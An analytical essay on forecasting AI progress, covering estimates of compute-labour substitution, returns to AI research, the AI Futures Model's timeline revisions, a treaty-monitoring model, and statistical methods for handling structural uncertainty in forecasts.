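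F(K, L) = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and adding labour keeps raising research effort even if compute stays fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort approaches a ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

The table shows how many times research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two start with equal weight.

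| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.893 | 1.40 | 7.3 | 30 | about 325 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | about 3,200 | None |

Multiplying AI labour by 100 multiplies research effort by 35 in the last row, but by just under 2 in the second. If a company only doubled its AI labour, research effort would rise by 47% in the last row and 33% in the second, and these gains would be hard to tell apart in practice. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With σ at 0.5, lowering the weight on compute from a half to a tenth would raise the ceiling from 2 to 10.

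### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.6. They had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The first specification measures research compute in FLOP and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes.

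The second specification measures research compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. It divides research compute by training compute, so a company that multiplies both by ten can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

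The estimates differ because the price of compute and the price of a frontier-scale experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A FLOP became far cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. But the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. By this measure, companies spent a larger share of their money on compute as it became more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace it with labour.

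This choice of unit hardly matters in the debated scenario, where AI improves its algorithms while all compute stays fixed, because dividing research compute by a constant only rescales it. The specifications therefore describe the same kind of future but give different estimates of σ from past data.

Whitfill and Wu see reasons to favour each specification. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed the estimate completely.

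The idea behind the second estimate is plausible, but the evidence for it seems weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the inputs they wanted to study. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. The estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 implies a very different ratio. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed.

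They also tried other periods, a DeepMind-only sample, and other ways of calculating prices. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. The first was usually well above 1 but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 325 times its starting level. That rules out endless acceleration but still allows a great deal of it, so over a few years, how far σ is below 1 may matter more than whether it is below 1.

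Whitfill and Wu urge caution about the results because the data are unreliable, only four companies contributed, and the companies' choices may have influenced prices as well as responded to them. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

Better evidence would have to show how large a useful experiment must be. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed. If AI researchers kept improving it, they could run more useful experiments without new chips. Labour would then replace compute in a way that Whitfill and Wu's assumption leaves out. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Small runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers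 can already extrapolate from very small ones.

### Do ideas get harder faster than AI labour grows?

Suppose labour can replace compute. Progress could still slow down if each improvement made the next one harder to find by more than it added to research capacity. The usual measure of this is the return to research effort,

r = λ / (1 − φ),

which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. When r is above 1, each round of research therefore more than pays for the next and progress accelerates.

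For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. Like the horizon on the AI 2027 model's 10% curve, efficiency then becomes infinite in a finite time, which here is about 15 times the length of the first doubling. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

How large r must be for an explosion depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, doubling labour less than doubles research effort, so r must exceed 2 when labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, no value of λ is enough, and φ must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

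Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether software progress would then accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares their estimate with others. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill studied language models and computer vision for Epoch AI in 2025.

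| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. All the central values are below 2, so they would be too low if σ were 1 and the weights were equal. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about a software intelligence explosion needs experiments.

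Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, take a more optimistic view of the same numbers. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else became a bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This result depends heavily on the second condition, and they list compute, data, tasks that are hard to automate and slow training runs as possible bottlenecks. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on working in parallel could also delay a singularity, even after AI automates research.

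A different objection is that the production function treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability* avoids this by separating how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. Both must improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if AI only learns new tasks, the same compute has to cover more of them.

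In simulations with wide ranges for the inputs, both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of runs, though according to the paper this figure should not be read as a probability. The growth rate of efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty. The elasticity, which measures how well automated tasks can make up for those only people can do, accounted for 2%. It ranged from 0 to 0.83, and the tasks are substitutes only above 1. If it had always been above 1, the human tasks would not have been a bottleneck, but the share of explosions would have risen only to 56%, the share of runs in which efficiency improved fast enough.

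The paper's model leaves out compute for experiments, an omission acknowledged in the paper. If experiments were a necessary complement to labour, the share of simulations that produce an explosion would fall from 49% to zero, because the model also assumes that ideas get harder to find. Adding this input could therefore affect the result more than any change to the elasticity in the model.

### Measuring the feedback loop directly

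Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right form for combining people, AI and experiments. They try to measure how strong the feedback loop is now, which does not require knowing the whole function. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the common scale for benchmarks that Ho and colleagues developed. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The loop keeps going only if those 7 points at least triple research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

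The best available figure is lower, at 9% per point. It spreads the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from AI over the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' report is very likely an overestimate, but even at 9% per point, a gain of 7 points would less than double research effort. They conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

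This conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year. Changing only that figure gives a return of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. If AI had only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4% per point and would fall short under either estimate. The calculation avoids choosing a production function, but it requires more accurate data than anyone outside the companies has.

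It also describes only the present. Cunningham and colleagues explain how a loop could exceed the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to almost nothing, overall efficiency would at most double. A loop could instead strengthen if better AI earned enough revenue to pay for more chips, since compute would then no longer be fixed. Including this effect requires five more elasticities, most of them poorly known.

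### What companies' own figures can settle

AI companies publish more about automation than they used to. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and that by August AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

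These figures are good evidence that AI labour is growing quickly, but weak evidence about σ, because a company whose researchers were all waiting for experiments could report the same numbers. Whether the extra labour matters depends on how much it sped up improvements in algorithms, and estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are too uncertain to show this.

Spending figures would help more. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on each input shows how much it thinks a little more of that input would add. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI labour takes a growing share of the budget even as it becomes cheaper, it is probably a good substitute for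 other inputs. But the hundredfold growth could also have come from a tiny base, as AI became able to do new tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the production functions give similar results when labour only doubles. An experiment that gave some teams a hundred times as much AI labour, with the same compute for experiments, would be far more informative.

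### An elasticity of one half in a model of an AI treaty

Policy researchers cannot wait for these measurements, so they choose a value. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumes research can catch up. Deterring this takes more and more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

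The model assumes that

speed of progress = productivity of the current AI × (research compute)^ε,

with ε set to one half. This ε is the response of progress to compute, which is different from σ. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an earlier paper in the same series, explains that halving the share of compute spent on research cuts the speed to 1/√2, or about 71%. Gan lists one half as an assumption, not an estimate. Multiplying the two terms also amounts to setting σ to 1, so AI that is ten times as productive makes progress ten times as fast however scarce compute is.

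Gan's sensitivity checks cover the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring, the spread of technology between countries, the discount rate and the length of the takeoff, but not ε. The check on compute growth partly makes up for this because, if a constant share of compute goes to research, ε affects the agreement only when multiplied by the growth rate of compute. Doubling either should therefore have much the same effect. Doubling the growth rate, so that compute doubles every three months instead of six, shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

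Gan's formula for two equally capable countries allows ε to be varied directly. In this version, cheating becomes worthwhile once a country has secretly made a year's worth of full-speed progress.

| Response of progress to compute (ε) | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21.9 |
| 0.5 (Gan's value) | 12.4 |
| 1 | 7.8 |

The value of ε matters less for some other questions. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same equation to study competing companies. In its model, an 18-month takeoff lengthens to 22.1 months when a company halves the share of compute it spends on research. If ε were 0.25 or 1 and the full-speed takeoff still took 18 months, the slower takeoff would take 20.6 or 23.4 months, respectively.

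Gan's main results hold for any positive relationship between an AI's capability and its productivity as a researcher, but they keep the power law in compute, which has no ceiling. A secret programme's research capacity therefore grows for as long as its stock of chips does, and the time it needs to catch up shrinks towards zero. If compute and labour are complements, a country with plenty of chips but too few capable researchers, human or AI, could reach a point where more chips barely help and its catch-up time stops falling. In Gan's main example, monitoring remains affordable as long as catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the agreement could last for the whole planned pause if the catch-up time levelled off above that.

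## The AI Futures Model and what changing the structure did to its dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model, in which research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. According to the AI Futures Project, changes to the modelling moved its forecast more than new evidence about AI did. Because the same forecasters published both models, the difference gives a rough idea of how much a forecast date can depend on a model's structure.

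### From automated coding to superintelligence

The model divides the leading AI company's progress into three stages. It first forecasts an "automated coder", AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff while using 5% of its compute. This milestone is less demanding than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be very fast and cheap.

To find the date, the model matches METR's time horizons to estimates of effective compute. It extends the resulting curve to the horizon that a forecaster thinks automated coding requires, which gives the effective compute needed. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve, set to reach 100% at that amount and to match an estimate of how much AI helps coders today. As the share rises, the company gets more coding labour and runs experiments faster. This improves its algorithms, which raises effective compute and automates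 more coding. Labour and experiment compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87.

The next stage automates "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and makes all the others obsolete. In the last stage, AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, which the forecasters define as being twice as far above the best humans as those humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

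Self-improvement accelerates if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose taste is the only thing improving. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1).

β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m sets how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland's medians are 0.315 and 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The AI 2027 model had used a b of about 0.7. With Lifland's inputs, b is below 1 in 38% of simulations, so the new model treats runaway improvement as possible but not typical. Superintelligence can still arrive without it, because the company keeps adding compute.

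### One number for the shape of the curve

In the AI Futures Model, a single parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" or d, determines whether time horizons grow exponentially, which is disputed. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many factors of ten of effective compute as the one before. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. It grows faster if d is below 1 and more slowly if d is above 1. The total needed for several doublings follows the same formula as AI 2027's 10% curve, with factors of ten of effective compute in place of months.

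The forecasters' median estimates of d are below 1. The next table shows the consequences for an AI that starts with a one-hour horizon, using 0.92 as an example. The unit is the growth in effective compute needed to double the horizon for the first time.

| d | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.92 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 17.9 | Never |
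| 1.05 | 8.7 | 28.0 | Never |

Lifland's median requirement for an automated coder is 125 years. An AI needs almost twice as much growth in effective compute to reach it when d is 1 as when d is 0.92, and nearly three times as much when d is 1.05.

The main reason for a d below 1 is the one behind AI 2027's curve, that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In comments on the December post, the AI Futures Project pointed a sceptical reader to a simple model of how this could happen. People start a task at performance h₀ and improve at rate h, while an AI starts higher, at a₀, but improves at a slower rate a. The AI stays ahead until people catch up, so

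time horizon = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a).

If the AI's rate rises from 90% to 99% of the human rate, its horizon becomes ten times longer. When the rates are equal, people never catch up and the horizon is infinite.

The reader, a physicist, objected that studies have found only logarithmic gains from giving AI more thinking time, and that these gains eventually hit a ceiling. Replacing the straight lines with logarithmic curves would not remove the infinity, since people would still never catch up with an AI that starts ahead and gains at least as fast. But a ceiling on AI performance would remove it if people could pass that ceiling by working longer. The argument therefore depends on whether AI will eventually use long stretches of time as well as people do, and METR's data provide little evidence about that.

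### Setting d to 1

When Kokotajlo set d to 1, which gives an exponential trend, and kept his other inputs, his date for an automated coder was delayed by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the exponential trend gave 2030. One user of the model's website got 2042 by setting d to 1. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that changing d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

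These results differ so much partly because the effect of d depends on the required horizon. In the table, raising the required horizon from one month to 125 years adds 4 units if d is 0.92 and 10.5 if d is 1. So forecasters who disagree about the required horizon will also disagree about how much the curve matters.

Kokotajlo also doubted that he should have kept his other inputs fixed. On his interpretation, an AI has a horizon of X if a company should use it for tasks much shorter than X and hire a person for tasks much longer than X. An exponential never produces an AI that is better than people at every length, so he thinks anyone who prefers one needs a different account of what a horizon means, which would change the requirement too. On the physicist's account, a programmer might spend a quarter of a 40-year career programming, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman,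 and even one month might be enough. The exponential is supposedly the slower curve, but it can give the earlier date, because it takes 7.4 units with a one-month requirement, while a d of 0.92 takes 9.7 units with a 125-year requirement.

Using one parameter, d, to set the shape of the curve is still useful, because anyone can change d and see how the date shifts. But d only selects among curves of one family, and changing it alone mixes the assumptions of people who interpret horizons differently.

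### Where the extra years came from

To explain the later dates, the AI Futures Project compared the two models using Lifland's median inputs. The AI 2027 model gave a date of January 2027 for a superhuman coder if horizons accelerated and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. The five-year gap between the accelerating version and the new model breaks down roughly as follows.

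| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changing how the model represents research. The new parameter estimates and the slower growth of compute and staff are changes to the inputs. The clearest contribution from new data was 0.6 years, which came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier medians implied.

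Structural changes account for only part of the three years, because some of the two-year delay came from correcting the mistake in the code that titotal's critique had exposed. Some of the shift was also not new in December, since earlier corrections prompted by critics had already moved Lifland's median back by more than two years. The division into years is approximate because the changes interact. For example, a limit on experiments matters more when AI supplies a lot of labour, so its effect depends on which changes the forecasters make first.

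A shift of three to five years is best read as evidence that errors of this size happen, not as an estimate of how wide the range of reasonable structures is. Both versions extend METR's horizons, measure progress in effective compute and give more weight to accelerating growth. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the two models could give similar dates and both be far off. All four changes moved the date in the same direction, which suggests that the old model overestimated the speed of progress but gives little indication of how a future correction might change the date.

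The old model's uncertainty range held up better than its median, so someone who had used the whole distribution would have had less to revise than someone who remembered only 2027. Lifland's published 80% interval had run to 2039, which included the new date. But the new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old median, compared with 50% under the old model.

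### A model with eight parameters

Kwa took the opposite approach to structural doubt and removed parts of the model. He counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and wrote a version with eight, in about 15 hours of work. He left out time horizons because he thought they were too poorly defined to settle the value of d. His main equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

S is the efficiency of algorithms, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so the equation divides L by 1 − f. The share f follows an S-curve in effective compute that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa deliberately made this assumption and others conservative, but still got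 a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research.

Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between the two models is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwa took his parameter values partly from other timelines models, and his version also models automation as an S-curve in effective compute. The milestones differ too, since automating 99% of AI research requires more than automating coding.

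The parameters with the largest effect in Kwa's simulations were β and the amount of effective compute needed to automate more tasks. He thinks that going from 50% to 73% automation could take from about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. He says any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it. He uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and researchers find neither a better architecture nor another productive way to spend resources. Much of the structural uncertainty is in this exception, and he doesn't include a probability for it in the 2036 claim.

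Kwa would replace horizons with "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up the people who use it. In his model, a speed-up of 1.6 means that AI does 37.5% of the work. Suppose AI's share of the work had reached that level at the start of 2026, up from 20% a year earlier. If it kept moving along the S-curve at the same pace, it would reach 95% at the end of 2029, which would be hard to reconcile with a date of 2049. But if the share had already been 30% at the start of 2025, the same calculation gives 2036. Uplift is closer than task length to what the forecasters want to know, but it can narrow the range of dates only if someone measures it accurately over several years. Kwa thought that testing his model on the past was probably impossible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

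### Adjustments made outside the model

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo treats the model's output as his final forecast. Lifland made his automated coder later but the steps after it faster.

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within a year of an automated coder | 26% | 30% |
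| Superintelligence within three years | 43% | 60% |

He gave two main reasons for the later dates. The model assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, although data might become a bottleneck. It could also have unknown limitations and mistakes. He had made a similar correction to the AI 2027 forecast, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and in hindsight considered 2030 the better date. He made a smaller correction for unknown mistakes this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

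Lifland's forecast of a faster takeoff mostly reflects factors the model leaves out. AI could automate the design and production of chips, and eventually much of the economy. A company with abundant AI labour could also turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland thought unknown mistakes would probably make takeoff slower, but that these omissions mattered more.

The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that automated coding was no more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably wrong, so he mostly followed the model. Caution and doubts about relying on METR's trend pushed him towards later dates, while private information pushed him towards earlier ones. He left the median unchanged and widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He thought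 disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

Lifland's adjustment for data represents structural doubt in a limited way. Lifland identifies a missing part of the model and the direction in which the omission probably moves the date. Someone could later add data to the equations and check whether the delay was about right. The adjustment for unknown mistakes is closer to an assertion, because 18 months can't be calculated from the possibility of errors. The one earlier success supports making some correction, but one case isn't enough to establish its size, or that errors usually make forecasts too early.

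When the direction of a model's errors is unknown, Kokotajlo's wider distribution seems the more natural response. Lifland's later 90th percentile does something similar on the slow side by leaving a 10% chance that coding won't be automated until 2085 or later. But the percentile doesn't specify why automation would take that long, so new data can't show him how much of the 10% to remove. Even so, omitting that 10% would imply that the model's equations were correct, which neither forecaster believes.

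### The 2026 updates

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's early 2032 median was already slightly earlier than his December figure. The forecasters had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. They now put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

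The faster doubling time came from data, but the lower requirement came from a new judgement about how horizons relate to real work. The data had also gone against Kokotajlo's view in December that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He had attributed the recent speed-up mainly to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace.

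He had also said in December that a trend in coding uplift would be a better guide than horizons, if anyone had measured one. With a study every six months, forecasters could estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. With his own settings, the model predicted a tenfold gain in coding speed in about May 2030, by which time AI would have the research taste of a typical researcher at an AI company. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added uplift and revenue as ways to forecast coding automation. Their dates became slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident because the modelling and evidence had improved.

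In December, leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. That falls between Kokotajlo's horizon-based dates for automated coding, which were 2029 with accelerating growth and 2034 with exponential growth. However, the revenue date would be almost two years later if revenue grew threefold a year instead. One would also expect it to be later than the coding date, because AI could automate coding long before it earned most of the world's income. Rough agreement between the two dates is therefore only weak support for either.

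Revenue and uplift are still useful because they don't depend on how long METR's tasks take people. Forecasters could use them to catch a mistake about what a long horizon means. Revenue, uplift and time horizon are not fully independent, though, because better models raise all three. A forecaster also still has to assume that each trend will continue.

On 10 November, after METR's study of faster progress at Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the forecasters and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which implies that they put it at 50% or more. This milestone comes after automated coding, so the new date is considerably earlier than the April medians. The forecasters' changes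 to the model had made their date later, but within a year they had moved back towards the earlier one.

Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought much of it was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He added that the early dates would move later if companies or governments slowed or paused frontier development. Progress might be slower even without a pause, so he wanted plans that could handle superintelligence in 2027 and would not fail if it took longer.

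## Methods for putting structural uncertainty into a forecast

Davidson and Lifland adjusted their forecast dates by hand to allow for flaws in the structure of their models. Statisticians have more systematic methods. Some combine several model structures, and others add an error term to a single model. Whether a forecaster needs these methods depends on how much structural uncertainty they can capture by varying the inputs of one model.

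### When varying the inputs is enough

Varying the inputs is enough when the rival structures are special cases of one flexible equation and the forecaster varies the extra parameter that separates them. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, calls this continuous model expansion. One of his examples is a 1962 reanalysis of Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights. An earlier analysis had assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution. George Box and George Tiao replaced that assumption with a family of distributions,

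p(e) ∝ exp(−½ |e|^(2/(1+α))),

where e is the error in scaled units. Setting α to 0 gives the normal distribution, 1 gives a distribution with more extreme errors, and values near −1 give an almost flat one. Box and Tiao then averaged over α instead of fixing it at 0, so their doubt about the form became doubt about a number.

The factor d in the AI Futures Model does the same for one family of growth curves. A forecaster could also combine the straight line and the logistic curve from the invented benchmark example. A curve halfway between them (with the line capped at 100) comes within half a point of all three scores and reaches 98 in 4.4 to 6.4 years, which fills the gap between the two original ranges. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) also prefer a larger model that contains the competing ones, though they warn that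 building one can take a lot of work.

Varying one model's inputs is not enough when rival models use different driving variables or thresholds, or when one has a mechanism that another lacks. A model that extrapolates time horizons by date has no input for compute, so it can't show what a slowdown in compute growth would do. Cotra could have varied the brain's computing power as widely as she liked without learning what a forecast based on task length predicts. GATE has no term for training data, so it can't represent a data shortage.

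A forecaster can write a larger equation that includes the missing piece, such as the earlier rule that split the credit equally between time and compute. But that changes the structure, and someone has to think of the larger equation first. Past data also may not determine the new parameter's value.

### How much of the spread comes from the choice of curve

The law of total variance splits the uncertainty in a forecast date into a part from the inputs and a part from the structure. If T is the date, and structure s has weight wₛ, mean date μₛ and variance σₛ², then

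Var(T) = Σ wₛσₛ² + Σ wₛ(μₛ − μ)²,

where μ is the overall mean. The first sum is the average variance within each structure and the second is the variance between them. Draper suggests using this as a "model uncertainty audit". A forecaster who runs one model sets the second sum to zero, usually without saying so.

In the invented example, the line reaches a score of 98 in 2.7 to 4.0 years and the logistic curve in 5.5 to 8.1 years. If the curves have equal weight and every date within each range is equally likely, the variance within each range is its width squared divided by 12. That gives 0.14 for the line and 0.56 for the logistic curve, or 0.35 on average. The two means, 3.35 and 6.80 years, are each 1.725 years from the overall mean, so the variance between the curves is 1.725², or 2.98. The total variance is 3.33, and about 90% of it comes from the choice of curve.

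The next table repeats the calculation with other weights and with the lower threshold of 80.

| Score to reach | Weight on the line | Variance from the choice of curve | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 50% | 89% | Anywhere from 4.0 to 5.5 years |
| 98 | 90% | 85% | 3.4 years |
| 98 | 10% | 67% | 6.7 years |
| 80 | 50% | about 5% | 1.8 years |

Even if a forecaster is 90% sure of the line, most of the forecast's variance comes from the remaining 10%. The curve hardly affects the forecast for a score of 80, so the importance of structure depends on the question the model is used to answer.

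Variance also has limits as a summary. With equal weights, the mean is 5.1 years, which is impossible under either curve. If the forecaster adds a third curve that levels off at 95, some draws never reach the threshold of 98, so the mean and variance are undefined. The probability of reaching the threshold by a given year is still defined, so it is safer to report.

Draper applied the audit to a real oil price forecast. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts, who ran 10 economic models under 12 scenarios, each a set of assumptions about inputs such as demand and economic growth. Their report focused on one reference scenario. Averaging the 10 models under that scenario gives a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

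Draper put all 12 scenarios back, gave the reference scenario a weight of 32%, and allowed for error in each model's predictions. The variance became 895, of which 354 came from the scenarios, 363 from differences between the models, and 178 from prediction error. Differences in model structure therefore accounted for about 40% of the variance. The expert group had shown that part but played down uncertainty in the inputs, a mistake that anyone who studies only structure could repeat.

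The wider forecast was better but still too narrow. Its 5th percentile was $20 and its 1st was $14, so the actual price fell just outside its 98% range. Draper reasonably says that decision makers would have hedged more if they had seen the wider forecast.

### Weights from the data

To average several structures, a forecaster has to weight them. Bayesian model averaging starts with a weight for each structure before seeing the data and updates it:

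new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the data under that structure.

That probability is an average over all the parameter values the structure allows, so a structure loses weight if most of its allowed values fit the observations badly. The forecaster then runs each model and combines the results using the new weights. Cotra's weights on her biological anchors were old weights, because she had no observations to update them with.

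Draper used the method on the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle exploded after rubber O-ring seals failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers had data on seal damage from 23 earlier flights. None had launched below 53°F, and the forecast was 31°F. Draper compared six equations for how damage depends on temperature and other conditions. Five were almost indistinguishable over the range of past flights, but at 31°F their average estimates of the chance of damage to a joint's primary seal ran from 54% to 97%. The sixth had no temperature effect and gave 5%. The data cut its weight from one in six to 0.5%.

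An earlier analysis that used one equation gave a 90% interval of 50% to 100% for the chance of damage. Averaging across equations widened the interval to 33% to 100%, and about 30% of the variance came from the choice of equation. The launch looked unacceptably dangerous either way, so the extra uncertainty would not have changed the right decision.

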